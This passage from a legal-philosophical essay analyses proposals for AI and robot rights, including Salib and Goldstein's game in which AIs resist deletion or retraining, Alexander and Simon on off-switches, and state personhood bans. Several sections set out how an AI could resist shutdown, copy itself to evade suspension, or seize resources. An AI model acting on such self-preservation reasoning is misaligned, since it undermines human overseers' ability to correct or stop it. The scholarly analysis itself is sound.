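*Robot Rights?* (Birhane and van Dijk, 2020), by a cognitive scientist and a design researcher, opposes robot rights, which it introduces as the proposal to give intelligent machines rights "comparable to 'human rights'". Critics may define the view they are attacking, and some philosophers do hold this one. But the paper concludes that robot rights don't exist outside fiction, which covers many more rights than its definition did, including Alexa's privacy and the apology that John might owe.

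The same mistake can be made with the word "person". Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026), which discusses a book on personhood by the philosopher Lisa Siraganian, lists campaigns to make legal persons of whales, the Colorado River and zygotes. It calls it odd that investors, environmentalists, indigenous activists and opponents of abortion have all chosen "the same solution". They have chosen the same word, but whether they have chosen the same solution depends on the legal positions each law creates. A river might get a claim against polluters, while a fetus's claim not to be killed would put a duty on a pregnant woman.

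Other writers avoid the mistake independently of Gunkel. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) explains that rights "do not necessarily come all at once" and that legal personhood is divisible. It gives the example of children, who can't vote or sue. Maastricht University's account of electronic persons likewise separates specific legal rights and responsibilities from human rights.

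*Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) asks whether robots have a right to use public spaces, and treats this as separate from whether they are persons. It also asks how far a ban on robots would infringe that right. The answer depends on what kind of right it is. If it is only a liberty, like the one in Virginia, a council that ends it infringes no right. The robots or their operators would need an immunity to prevent the council from ending it.

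So the complaint is accurate about only some of the debate. Thomas Basbøll, Gunkel's opponent over the Virginia law, goes further and remarks that anyone who has heard of animal rights or the rights of companies already knows that rights need not be human rights. This is true, but people can forget it in a particular argument. The signatories of the open letter knew that companies have rights, since they discussed companies, yet they still warned that a legal status for paying damages might lead to citizenship.

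### Can a machine have any rights at all?

Birhane and van Dijk have a reply that would make their definition less important. They deny that robots are the kind of thing that can be granted or refused rights. On their view, being human means having a lived, bodily experience of a world shared with others. Tools matter as parts of human lives, as a blind person's cane does by extending the body's reach. They see a robot as a more complicated tool of the same sort.

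They support this with the experiments of the psychologist Stanley Milgram, whose subjects believed they were giving painful electric shocks to another person. That person was an actor who received no shocks, so although some subjects were badly upset afterward, they hadn't hurt him. Birhane and van Dijk think treating a robot as a slave is similar. It might be bad for the person who does it, or for society, but the robot isn't someone who can be wronged.

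If Birhane and van Dijk are right, robots can't have moral claims, even if we divide rights into four kinds. You couldn't owe a robot dignity or an apology. This is a serious reply to Löhr, whose argument depends on the robot itself being owed something. It would not persuade someone who thinks a future machine might have experiences, and they only say they doubt that one ever will.

The argument doesn't carry over to legal rights. A company has no lived experience, but it can own land and sue people. In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024), a later and longer paper written with the law professor Frank Pasquale, Birhane and van Dijk say that the best comparison is with corporate rights, not human rights. They think corporate rights have harmed workers, consumers and voters, and they fear that robot rights would shield AI companies from accountability. This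 fear makes sense only if legislators *can* give robots legal rights. So the claim that machines can't have rights must be about moral rights, and the legal argument must be that giving them rights would be a bad idea.

Their legal argument would be stronger if it separated the positions. In the paper's introduction, reproduced in barnoldlaw's blog post *Robot Rights?* (2024), they worry that companies will program machines to claim rights "to be left alone by the state". That sounds like an immunity against regulation, which could do a lot of harm. A robot's duty to compensate Luc is different, and would be harmful mainly if it released the manufacturer from liability. They also compare robot rights to gun owners' rights in the United States. But those rights belong to the owners, not the guns, so the example suggests that companies could block regulation with their own rights, without needing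 any for their robots.

### The fear for human beings

The legal scholar Raffael Fasel takes seriously the fear that rights for AI would weaken the position of humans. In *Robot Rights without Human Frights* (2025), he traces the danger to the usual reason for granting such rights, that an individual AI system has some important characteristic. According to an earlier talk, summarised in Queen Mary University of London's *Robot rights without human frights* (2023), this reasoning threatens the basic equality of human beings, and vulnerable people most of all.

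Suppose legislators gave a robot a claim not to be destroyed, on the ground that it could plan for its future. People might then ask whether a man with severe dementia, who can't plan, has a weaker claim to life than the robot. Pointing out that the robot can't vote wouldn't help, because a single right is enough to raise the question. This argument is probably the best reply to Gunkel, since it concerns the *reason* for a right, which may apply to humans even if the robot never gets another right.

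Fasel would give any such rights to robots as members of a group, which he calls a "quasi species". An individual robot's abilities would then make no difference, just as the man with dementia has human rights because he is human. Justice Peters used a similar idea to explain why infants have rights although they can't bear duties. Groups of robots would be harder to define than species, because a software update can change a robot's abilities overnight. It is also unclear how reassuring this solution would be if one of these groups turned out to be better at planning than humans.

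Dividing rights still helps to show that the fear applies to claims robots would have for their own sake. The resolution reserved electronic personhood for the most sophisticated robots because victims might have nobody else to claim from. This doesn't imply that a less sophisticated human deserves less.

### What a right is and who should have one

Another reply is that Hohfeld's analysis covers what a right consists of, but not who should have one. Gunkel accepts this. He says we have to turn to the will and interest theories for an answer, and he declines to say whether any robot should have rights. An opponent can therefore accept his account of the four elements and still oppose giving robots any of them.

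This limits what the complaint can achieve but doesn't answer it. Gunkel and Löhr object to a bad inference, from "robots shouldn't have human rights" to "robots shouldn't have any rights". That inference is bad even if robots should have none. Anyone who rejects a right to privacy for Alexa has to give a reason that concerns privacy, such as that the family is a better holder of the right, and can't rely on the absurdity of Alexa voting.

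Opponents can also say that one right may lead to others even if it doesn't logically include them. American companies had property and contracts long before the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United* (2010) that the government couldn't restrict their independent spending on elections. This history gives some support to Birhane and colleagues' comparison with corporate rights. But companies still can't vote or marry, so it doesn't justify fearing that electronic persons would gain every right at once. Someone who opposes electronic persons for this reason should say which right would come next and why. For a robot whose only job was to pay Luc, the next right would probably be protection for the money in its fund.

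## Contract, property and the right to sue: proposals to give AI systems some rights only

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the law should let some future AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue, because this would make those systems less likely to attack people. Their proposal starts with these rights, whereas the idea of electronic persons began with a duty to pay.

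The argument depends only on how the systems would behave, not on whether they are conscious. Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, have in mind AI that can plan far ahead and anticipate how people will respond, and whose goals differ somewhat from its owner's. It is also "moderately powerful", meaning that people can't reliably control it but it can't be sure of beating them.

### Why both sides would attack

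At present an AI system is the property of a company, which is legally free to delete or retrain it. Suppose a system's goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible. The company gains nothing from the primes, so it has a reason to replace the system with one that spends all its time on work that earns money. The system will find no more primes if it is deleted, so it has a reason to stop the company from deleting it, and to stop any government that would side with the company.

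Salib and Goldstein turn this into a game with two players, "humans" and "AIs". Each can ignore the other or attack, which means trying to disempower the other for good. Shutting an AI down counts as an attack, and so does retraining it. The numbers stand for how well each side does by its own lights:

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
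| Humans ignore AIs | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AIs hold back, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. So whatever the AIs do, humans do better by attacking, and the same is true of the AIs. Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

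Only the ranking of the numbers matters. It rests on four assumptions: the winner gains the loser's resources, fighting destroys some of the resources at stake, attacking is better than defending, and a war in which both sides attack destroys the most.

An AI with no legal duties is, by Hohfeld's definition, at liberty to attack us. Legislators could remove that liberty by imposing a duty not to attack, but the duty wouldn't deter an AI that already expects people to delete it, because it would have nothing more to lose by breaking the law.

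A claim not to be deleted or needlessly retrained seems more promising. Humans could still make AIs work on human projects nearly all the time, but would have to treat them a little better. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI obeys under these conditions because it gets 1,500 by obeying and would get only 1,000 by fighting. Humans get 3,500 when it obeys.

This peace depends heavily on the numbers. The AIs must get more than 1,000, or they will fight. Humans must get more than 3,000, or they will do better by leaving the AIs alone, and then the AIs will attack. The two sides therefore need more than 4,000 between them. If an unopposed attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there isn't enough to share, and no protective claims will keep the peace. The AIs would also have reason to doubt the promise, because each protection leaves humans with less than they could have by withdrawing it.

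### How trade is meant to change the game

An ordinary sale can be a prisoner's dilemma too. If no court will enforce the deal, the buyer does best by taking the goods without paying, and the seller by taking the money without delivering. Each expects this of the other, so they don't trade. An enforceable contract removes the temptation to cheat, because the party who cheats will have to pay damages and legal costs.

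Humans and AIs could make small contracts that a court could enforce. The AI that looks for primes might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked, and the two sides could then make another deal. They can't solve their problem with a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it.

Salib and Goldstein suppose that each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each has gained 5,001, which is more than it could have gained from an unopposed attack:

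| | AIs attack | AIs trade |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans trade | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Attacking is no longer the dominant strategy, because a player who expects the other to trade does better by trading. Humans also have a selfish reason to keep honouring the AIs' rights, which they lacked when those rights only disadvantaged them.

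There is some evidence that trade has this effect on people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make the idea plausible, but the people studied were roughly equal in ability and could not copy themselves, as AI systems might.

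### What the three rights contain

The ability to make a contract is a power, because using it gives both parties new claims and duties. After the vaccine deal, the AI has a claim to computing time and a duty to deliver the vaccine. The AI also needs a liberty to use this power. Hohfeld's landowner who had promised not to sell could still sell, but wronged someone by doing so. Likewise, if a company were entitled to forbid its AI to make contracts and did so, the AI could still make them but would wrong the company each time.

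Property is a bundle of rights, as it was for the owner of the computer. The AI needs a liberty to spend its computing time on primes, a claim that others not take that time, and a power to trade some of it. Salib and Goldstein warn that without property rights, governments or private individuals could seize whatever the AI earned. A claim protects the AI against a thief. But if its maker had the legal power to transfer the AI's earnings to itself, the AI would lose everything without anyone breaking a duty, so it also needs an immunity against that power. The immunity must have exceptions, because otherwise no court could make the AI pay its debts.

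The right to sue is a power to have a court enforce a claim, so it is useless to someone with no claims. Contracts would give AIs some claims. Salib and Goldstein also want AIs to be able to bring tort cases, which requires a further claim that people not deliberately destroy them. Without that claim, they say, an offer to an AI would look more like a threat. They are less sure that AIs need a claim against careless damage, since a very capable system might be better than people at preventing accidents.

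The package therefore includes something close to the protective claim that failed to keep the peace by itself. It also gives the AI a way to pursue its own goals and humans a way to gain from letting it do so.

The rights to make contracts, hold property and sue are not enough if a company still owns the AI, because the company could put it to work all day and leave it no time to earn anything. The owner must therefore also lose some of its liberties and powers over the AI, and perhaps the AI needs an immunity against being anyone's property.

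Salib and Goldstein rely on people's interest in continuing to trade with AI systems, rather than on an immunity that would stop legislators from repealing those systems' rights. A constitution could supply such an immunity, but it wouldn't physically restrain people who had decided to attack.

### Votes, copies and secrets

Salib and Goldstein don't think AIs need all the rights humans have. They take no firm view on political rights. AIs without a vote might worry that governments would tax away their earnings, but foreign companies can't vote either, and governments seldom tax them so heavily that trading becomes pointless.

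They would deny AIs the right to reproduce or improve themselves, and any broad right to privacy. An AI can copy itself far faster than people can raise children. One that improved itself quickly might soon have no reason to trade with humans, and people who expected this might attack first. Privacy would make it harder to know how powerful an AI had become, and wars often start because the two sides disagree about who would win.

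To withhold a liberty from AIs, legislators have to impose a duty. If no law forbids AIs to copy themselves, for example, they have no duty not to, so they are at liberty to do it. Withholding a power requires no such step, because AIs have no power to vote unless a law grants it.

Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs would need duties. They suggest forbidding AIs to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve their own abilities without human oversight. AIs might also have to keep records of how they use computing power. An AI with money and contracts has something to lose, so penalties could deter it. Salib and Goldstein would base the penalty on how far a violation helped the AI toward uncontrollable power, so an AI could be penalized heavily before anyone was harmed.

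### Does the game hold up?

The second table has two stable outcomes, mutual trade and mutual attack. If humans attack, an AI still gets nothing by trading but gets 1,000 by attacking. So each side will attack if it is sufficiently afraid that the other will. If each thinks there is an even chance of this, attacking is worth 3,000 on average, and trading is worth half of what peaceful trade would bring. Peaceful trade would then have to bring more than 6,000 for trading to be the better choice, which takes over 2,000 deals instead of 1,667.

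Salib and Goldstein see this as a reason to grant the rights early, before AIs are dangerous, because humans would then be giving up something valuable to show that they mean to trade. One worry is that such rights would be hard to take back. They reply that if AIs did something frightening, people would unite to override the rights. But that prospect weakens the signal, since an AI can't put much trust in rights that people will set aside when they are scared.

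The arithmetic also leaves out people's usual preference for a gain today over the same gain later. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that including this would generally just require more trades. But if each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000, and attacking remains better. They could answer that there would be billions of trades, so close together that each would be worth almost as much as the one before.

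A more serious problem is that an attacker in the model ends up with 5,000 in total, however late the attack comes, so someone who attacks after a thousand profitable trades loses the profits from them. In the article's appendix, which uses smaller numbers, three rounds of cooperation yield 12 and an attack yields 10, so cooperation is the better choice. But an attacker who kept the 8 earned in the first two rounds would finish with 18. If attackers can keep their earlier gains, the choice depends on how much trade lies ahead. With the original numbers, each side would always have to expect at least another 1,667 deals for cooperation to be worthwhile.

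That depends on whether people will still have anything to sell. Salib and Goldstein answer with the economic idea of comparative advantage. Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour, could do her own tax return in half an hour. She pays Betty $300 to do it, because the half hour is worth $500 to her. In the same way, an AI might pay people to look after its servers even if it could do the job better with robots, because controlling the robots would use chips it could otherwise use to look for primes.

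This works only if people don't use up whatever the AI is short of. People can live without advanced chips but not without energy. An AI short of energy would have a reason to take the world's supply and, in the article's words, "let humans starve in the dark". Salib and Goldstein suggest that a very capable AI might end the shortage by building fusion reactors. That is possible, but relying on it to keep the peace would be risky.

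Rights could also make AIs more dangerous by making them richer. Salib and Goldstein reply that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so the worst that rights can do is delay the war. They concede that a later war could be worse, because the AI might have grown too strong to beat. Their reply also depends on the first game being right. If the AI would have kept obeying without rights, making it richer could create a new danger.

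The comparison with protective claims may not be fair either. In the model, trade creates value over thousands of rounds, while humans and an obedient AI share one fixed sum. But an AI that works without pay can also design one vaccine after another. Including that repeated output wouldn't remove the AI's reasons to rebel, but it would show that exploitation is more tempting to humans than the tables suggest.

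### A charter for an AI

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can put together differently for different purposes. It argues that we should ask which bundle would be useful and stop asking what an AI really is.

Leibo and colleagues are especially interested in AI systems without owners. A program might earn enough to pay for its own servers, keep running after its owner dies, and cause harm years later, when there is nobody to sue. They would let a court hold the program itself responsible by seizing its money or "arresting" its software. They argue that requiring every AI to have a responsible owner or guardian wouldn't be enough, because owners die and can hide behind shell companies.

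Their precedent is maritime law, which lets a claimant sue a ship and have a court sell it if the owners don't appear. Alexander and colleagues read such cases differently. American courts have heard cases against 422 casks of wine and against a consignment of Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness, without supposing that either had any responsibilities. Naming the thing lets the court bind absent or unknown owners. This fits Hohfeld's view that a right "against a thing" is a set of rights against people. Because the suit binds owners, the ship is a weaker precedent for a program that has none.

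For an AI that pursues a set goal by itself, Leibo and colleagues suggest a status called the Chartered Autonomous Entity, with three rights and four duties. They list these without defining them, but in Hohfeld's terms they probably amount to the following:

| Item | Position | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Right to perpetuity | Claim, immunity or both | Others may not delete the AI, or have no power to authorise its deletion |
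| Right to property | Bundle | It can use, protect and transfer what it owns |
| Right to contract | Power | It can bind itself and others by agreement |
| Mandate adherence | Duty | It must keep to the purpose in its charter |
| Transparency | Duty | It must disclose certain information, perhaps to a regulator |
| Systemic non-harm | Duty | It must not endanger systems that others depend on |
| Self-maintenance | Duty | It must keep itself in working order |

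Changing a right or duty produces a different kind of legal person. For example, a Flexible Autonomous Entity has no duty to keep to a mandate. A Temporary Autonomous Entity has no right to exist forever and has a duty to delete itself in certain circumstances.

Unlike Salib and Goldstein's package, the list includes no right to sue. Someone else would have to enforce the entity's contracts, or legislators would have to add the power to sue. The duty of self-maintenance also fits oddly with the right to perpetuity. The right would protect the AI's existence, but the duty, if it means that the AI must keep itself running, would deny it the liberty to shut itself down.

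Leibo and colleagues call personhood a bundle of obligations that an AI and society owe each other. This covers duties and claims but not powers. They also say that having a right to do something means being able to do it without sanction, which describes a liberty. An AI today can put its name to a contract without being punished, but it lacks the power to bind anyone by doing so.

Leibo and colleagues deal better with the practical problem of telling one AI from another, which Salib and Goldstein leave open. Dishonest directors sometimes close an indebted company and start a new one to escape its debts. An AI could similarly copy itself and abandon the original. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest registering AIs, recording which system created which, and refusing to let unregistered ones trade. A ban on AI personhood, such as some American states have passed, would presumably rule out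 all these versions, including those that consist mostly of duties.

### Switching off an AI that has rights

One objection to a right to perpetuity is that the AI may turn out to be dangerous. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark have warned that AI rights could make it harder to switch such a system off. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) argue that American law could grant these rights and still allow a dangerous system to be switched off.

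They distinguish a kill-switch, which deletes the system, from an off-switch, which suspends it and saves its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its current state so that someone can restart it. They assume for the sake of argument that some future AI is a person with a right to continue existing. Deleting it would then be like killing it, but suspending it would be more like quarantine, involuntary hospitalization or pretrial detention. The law permits all three for human beings, who keep their rights throughout.

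In Hohfeld's terms, an AI can have a claim without an immunity that protects it. Suppose that an AI has a claim that its operator not switch it off, so the operator has a duty to leave it running. A judge may have the power to end that duty by ordering a suspension, in which case the AI has no immunity against the order. The order may also give the operator a new duty to switch the AI off.

If an AI had an immunity against shutdown as well as a claim against it, no judge or official could validly order a shutdown. The operator would still have a duty to leave the AI running, and would wrong it by pressing the switch even in an emergency. Neither the claim nor the immunity would physically stop the switch from working.

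Due process requires a fair procedure, usually including notice and a hearing, before the government takes away someone's life, liberty or property. It limits how the judge may use the power to suspend an AI, but doesn't remove the power. An order made without the required procedure would be invalid, so the AI would have an immunity against being suspended without it, but would still have a liability to suspension after a fair procedure.

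Alexander and Simon describe the right to continued existence as something like a "non-derogable" right, which a government may not set aside even in an emergency. This is a narrow immunity, because it protects the AI from deletion but allows suspension. They therefore find the kill-switch much harder to justify than suspension.

Giving an AI notice of a hearing could be dangerous, because it might copy itself elsewhere before the hearing. The hearing might have to come after action is taken against the AI, as it does when the police arrest someone. Alexander and Simon propose periodic or continual safety reviews, perhaps with the help of a trusted AI system.

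A suspension is reversible only if someone is willing to restart the AI, and an AI that is never restarted is hardly better off than one that has been deleted. A suspended AI would need a claim to have its case reviewed, and because it couldn't sue while switched off, someone else would need the power to sue on its behalf. An off-switch also doesn't settle whether the company may change the AI's goals before restarting it, which the company would often want to do.

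These details also matter for safety, because a shutdown counts as an attack in Salib and Goldstein's game. An AI that expected never to run again after being switched off would have about as much reason to resist that as to resist being destroyed. Alexander and Simon think rights would make AIs more willing to cooperate. They compare dealing with AIs that have rights to bringing in a cooperative suspect, and dealing with AIs that have none to defusing a minefield in a hailstorm. The comparison is fair if AIs trust that their rights will be upheld, as a cooperative suspect trusts that there will be a trial.

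They see no such difficulty for AIs with the status of a company, because the state can dissolve a company whenever it chooses. But dissolving a company ends its legal positions without stopping a program from running, so someone still has to turn the program off. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, whom they quote, objects on the AI's behalf that corporate personhood "barely touches the problem of slavery and murder".

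### Rights that we couldn't choose

The proposals so far are based on the assumption that legislators may pick an AI's rights from a list. Alexander and colleagues think this would be a mistake for some future systems. They argue that the law has two kinds of person. It creates companies, so it can decide what rights they have, but it only recognises human beings, who are persons whether or not a legislature acknowledges them. Recognition brings the rights to life and due process, freedom from slavery, and freedom of conscience and speech.

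If an AI were a person by nature, we couldn't give it the right to make contracts and own property while denying it freedom from slavery. A government that did this to a human being would violate her rights, however useful the arrangement was.

Leibo and colleagues reject the distinction. They hold that communities confer every kind of personhood, and that looking for natural persons is a leftover from the search for essences. This makes it hard to say that a society which kept slaves was *mistaken* about who was a person. They can still condemn such a society by its consequences or by the standards of another society, but many people will want to say more.

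Salib and Goldstein have an easier reply, because they claim only to show which rights would make humans safer. They accept that AI welfare may come to matter morally, and that their recommendations don't take it into account.

The argument about natural persons is also weaker than it may seem, because natural persons don't all have the same rights. For example, the law lets children back out of most contracts. Alexander and colleagues themselves accept that some rights, such as those of citizenship, may depend on a legal act. Being a person by nature might therefore guarantee a core of claims and immunities, while legislators decide which of many powers to grant. They would find it harder to deny a right to privacy than a right to vote.

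Alexander and Simon judge that today's language models don't meet the usual criteria for natural personhood, such as sentience and the capacity for self-government. If they are right, legislators are free to decide which rights, if any, to give these systems.

### Who would profit?

Critics of corporate personhood, such as Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale, worry more about companies profiting from AI rights while escaping responsibility than about what AIs deserve.

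A company could set up an AI that trades shares in its own name with a small fund. The AI might pay the company large fees in good years, then ruin its customers in a bad one, and they could claim only what was left in the fund. Leibo and colleagues describe a similar imbalance under present law, since an owner may take the profits from an AI and then deny responsibility for decisions the owner didn't foresee.

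Their remedy is to make AIs hold registered capital or insurance. They borrow the idea from Roman law, under which a master could let a slave do business with a separate fund called a *peculium*. The master was liable for the slave's debts only up to the value of the fund. This precedent both supports and weakens their proposal, because the limit protected the master.

As with electronic persons, the harm would come mainly from releasing the company from its duty to pay. Legislators could let the AI make contracts and own a fund but leave the company liable for whatever the fund can't cover.

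Under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, the company would seem to lose out, because the AI would keep its earnings and spend them on primes. They don't expect companies to give AIs bank accounts unless the law requires it. But a company could train an AI whose goal was to make the company rich. Such an AI might have every right on their list and still hand over all its earnings voluntarily, which an immunity against having its money taken wouldn't prevent.

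## Laws and opinion polls: AI rights as one question or as many

While scholars were working out which rights an AI might have, several American states passed or considered laws to stop any AI from becoming a legal person.

### Idaho, Utah and Ohio

Idaho passed the first of these laws in 2022. It states that "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted ..." (Idaho Statutes, *Personhood Status*, 2026). A second sentence protects companies, towns and other bodies that Idaho already recognised as legal persons. The first draft lacked both that sentence and the word "nonhuman", so read literally it would have denied personhood to humans as well as other animals. The sponsor, Tammy Nichols, introduced a corrected bill a few days later (Liebman, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, 2026). The House passed it 50–17 and the Senate 30–5 (Idaho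 Legislature, *House Bill 720*, 2022).

Nichols said that farming businesses had come to her because they were worried about animal personhood, and AI was not the main concern. She also told colleagues that robot workers at a planned brothel in Texas were about to get workers' rights, but Liebman calls her examples apocryphal.

Utah followed with Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024), under which a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" eleven kinds of thing. The list begins with AI and includes weather, plants and astronomical objects. Legislators in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied it into their own bills, as the summary of Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 721* illustrates. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) notes that most of these states never debated AI separately. The Washington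 bill, for instance, came three months after voters in the city of Everett gave legal rights to a river.

Ohio's House Bill 469, which Thaddeus Claggett introduced in late 2025, covers only AI. It would deny every AI system "the status of person or any form of legal personhood", and declare that none is conscious. Ehrett (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* that the bill would also bar an AI from marrying, owning property or serving as a company's director or manager. If an AI caused harm, its owner or user would be responsible, unless the law on defective products made the manufacturer responsible.

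Claggett proposed the ban on marriage to keep AI systems from getting a spouse's legal powers, such as making medical or financial decisions for someone else, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*.

Ohio's bill was still pending at the end of June 2026. Oklahoma's House passed a ban 94–2 in March, and a Senate committee had approved it by 20 April, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). Tennessee's legislature passed a bill that excludes AI from the definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person" (AI Law Wiki, *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026*, 2026), and the governor signed it (AI Law Wiki, *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026*, 2026).

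The Regulatory Review also counts a North Dakota law of 2023 as a ban, but Liebman explains that it only defines the word "person". The original bill would have denied AI systems and corporations personhood "or any right personhood entails". Without those last words, it is hard to tell which rights a ban on personhood rules out.

### Protection without personhood

Suppose Idaho's legislators wanted to forbid people from deleting a certain kind of AI without good reason. Whether they could do this without making the AI a person depends partly on what "person" means, which Idaho's law doesn't define.

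Gray and Salmond both held the traditional definition, under which anything that has rights or duties is a legal person, so a single claim would make an AI a person. The legal theorist Visa Kurki instead treats personhood as a cluster of rights, duties and abilities, none of which is necessary or sufficient. On his view, an AI could have a claim or two without being a person, though there is no exact number at which it would become one.

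Utah defines "legal personhood" as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or of some other person, such as a company. This could refer to any of those rights or only to the whole set, and Liebman finds problems with both readings. If an AI may not have any of a person's rights, then presumably an animal may not either, since the law denies legal personhood to animals too. Yet Utah forbids people to torture animals and lets owners leave money in trust for their pets. If the law rules out only the whole set, it rules out very little, because even children lack some of the rights that adults have. A third reading is that an AI may have some of these rights but not too many, which leaves judges to set the limit.

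Liebman thinks that cruelty laws give animals rights. As with Happy the elephant, someone could answer that people owe the duties in these laws to the public rather than to the animals. Either way, Idaho and Utah have kept their cruelty laws alongside their bans, so a similar rule about AI would probably be valid too. Some supporters of Utah's ban took this view of nature. Senator Mike Kennedy said that the legislature could give the Great Salt Lake a right to "be functional" without making it a person.

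It is less clear whether an AI could have a claim of its own:

| Possible rule | Idaho and Utah | Ohio's bill |
|---|---|---|
| People owe the public a duty not to mistreat an AI | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| An AI has its own claim not to be deleted | Unclear | Probably barred |
| An AI has the power to make contracts or sue | Unclear | Probably barred |
| An AI owns property | Unclear | Barred |
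| An AI serves as a company director | Not mentioned | Barred |

The bans also limit what officials can do. In Hohfeld's terms, Utah's courts and town councils have a disability, because they cannot make an AI a person. The law also names the state legislature, but later legislators can repeal it like any ordinary statute. The Regulatory Review therefore overstates the effect of these laws when it describes them as closing the question permanently. It correctly notes that none of them has an expiry date, and suggests that legislators should have to renew such bans every ten years. The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law for violating the separation of powers, and the case was pending in June 2026.

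### The case for a blanket ban

Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, thinks an AI should have no more rights than a hammer. He worries mainly that companies will blame their machines. He wants a company to be held responsible when its self-driving car crashes or its chatbot encourages a child to self-harm, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026).

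In *Should AIs be people too?*, Brakel (2026) warns that a company might deliberately set up an AI as a legal person to take its risks, then let the AI fail when things went wrong. Brakel, who works at the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, also doubts that we could punish an AI. We don't know whether a fine or the threat of being switched off would deter it as prison deters people. An AI can also become a million near-identical AIs overnight, which would make "one person, one vote" meaningless.

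Ehrett adds that it is hard to say which thing we would be holding responsible, because a chatbot is only a way of using a model that runs in many data centres at once. He also expects that an AI's maker would become its guardian and speak publicly for its interests. Even a purely protective right could then help the company. If regulators ordered it to retrain a dangerous model, the company might object that the model had a right not to be altered.

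This is a good reason to ban personhood as a whole rather than a list of rights. Legislators can't foresee every legal position that a company might exploit, and if they forbid AI systems to own property or make contracts, the company's lawyers will look for something the list left out. A blanket rule is also easy to apply, because a judge doesn't have to work out how intelligent an AI is, or whether it has feelings, before deciding that it can't be a defendant.

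But a ban doesn't by itself make anyone pay for harm. The Idaho and Utah laws don't mention compensation, so if nobody had been careless, Luc, whose arm the hospital robot broke, might still have no one to claim from. A separate rule in Ohio's bill puts the duty to compensate on the owner or user. That rule would work equally well without the declaration that AI isn't conscious, so legislators could keep the rule permanently and review the declaration as the science develops. In a survey that The Regulatory Review cites, the median estimate among 582 AI researchers was a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI would have some form of inner experience within a decade.

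A ban also leaves companies free to use their own rights. When the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, the company's lawyers argued that the First Amendment protects speech whether or not the speaker is human. The judge was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The company could have won this argument without anyone recognising the chatbot as a person.

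Ehrett supports the aims of Ohio's bill but criticises its drafting. Its definition of AI seems to cover almost everything in computing, "from calculators on up". He also thinks that declaring AI systems nonsentient suggests the matter was in doubt, since nobody passes laws to clarify that hammers and hatchets aren't persons.

### Argentina's companies without people

President Javier Milei of Argentina wants to attract AI businesses by giving them their own legal form. In the *Financial Times* in June 2026, he proposed "non-human corporations", companies "operated by AI agents or robots", and compared the idea to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602, as RealClearWorld's *Milei’s AI Gamble* (2026) reports.

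His government had already sent the Senate a bill. Article 14, quoted in MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*, covers companies that do business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and need no human staff for their ordinary operation. Such a company could sign contracts and hold assets and wouldn't need human shareholders, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). It would have to pay out of its own assets for any damage its systems caused. In elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria*, an official gave the example of an algorithm that writes news stories and that a newspaper could hire as a company.

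In Hohfeld's terms, the company would have a power to make contracts, the bundle of property rights and a duty to compensate people, while the AI would have none of these. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* explains that a program like ChatGPT would not become a legal person, because the rights and duties would belong to the company. The AI would do the work of the managers who act for an ordinary company, and the original bill allowed AI agents to make up the whole board. In Salib and Goldstein's proposal, by contrast, the AI has rights of its own. A company without shareholders comes fairly close to that, since no human investor would be entitled to the profits.

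The bill still relies on people for some things. The Next Web reports that the bill's most autonomous type of company would need a human representative for any act that requires a person's signature. When set up, it would also need a human founder with unlimited liability for its obligations.

One critic called the plan "programmed impunity", according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. Yuval Noah Harari objected that nobody can send an AI to prison. Milei replied in Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026) that if AI-run firms are riskier than others, there is *more* reason to make them legal persons, because their victims will need some assets to claim against, which he prefers to "no protection at all".

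But victims could also have a claim against the people who own or run the AI, as they would under Ohio's bill. Limited liability usually takes that claim away, so whether Luc would be better off under Milei's plan depends on how much money the company has.

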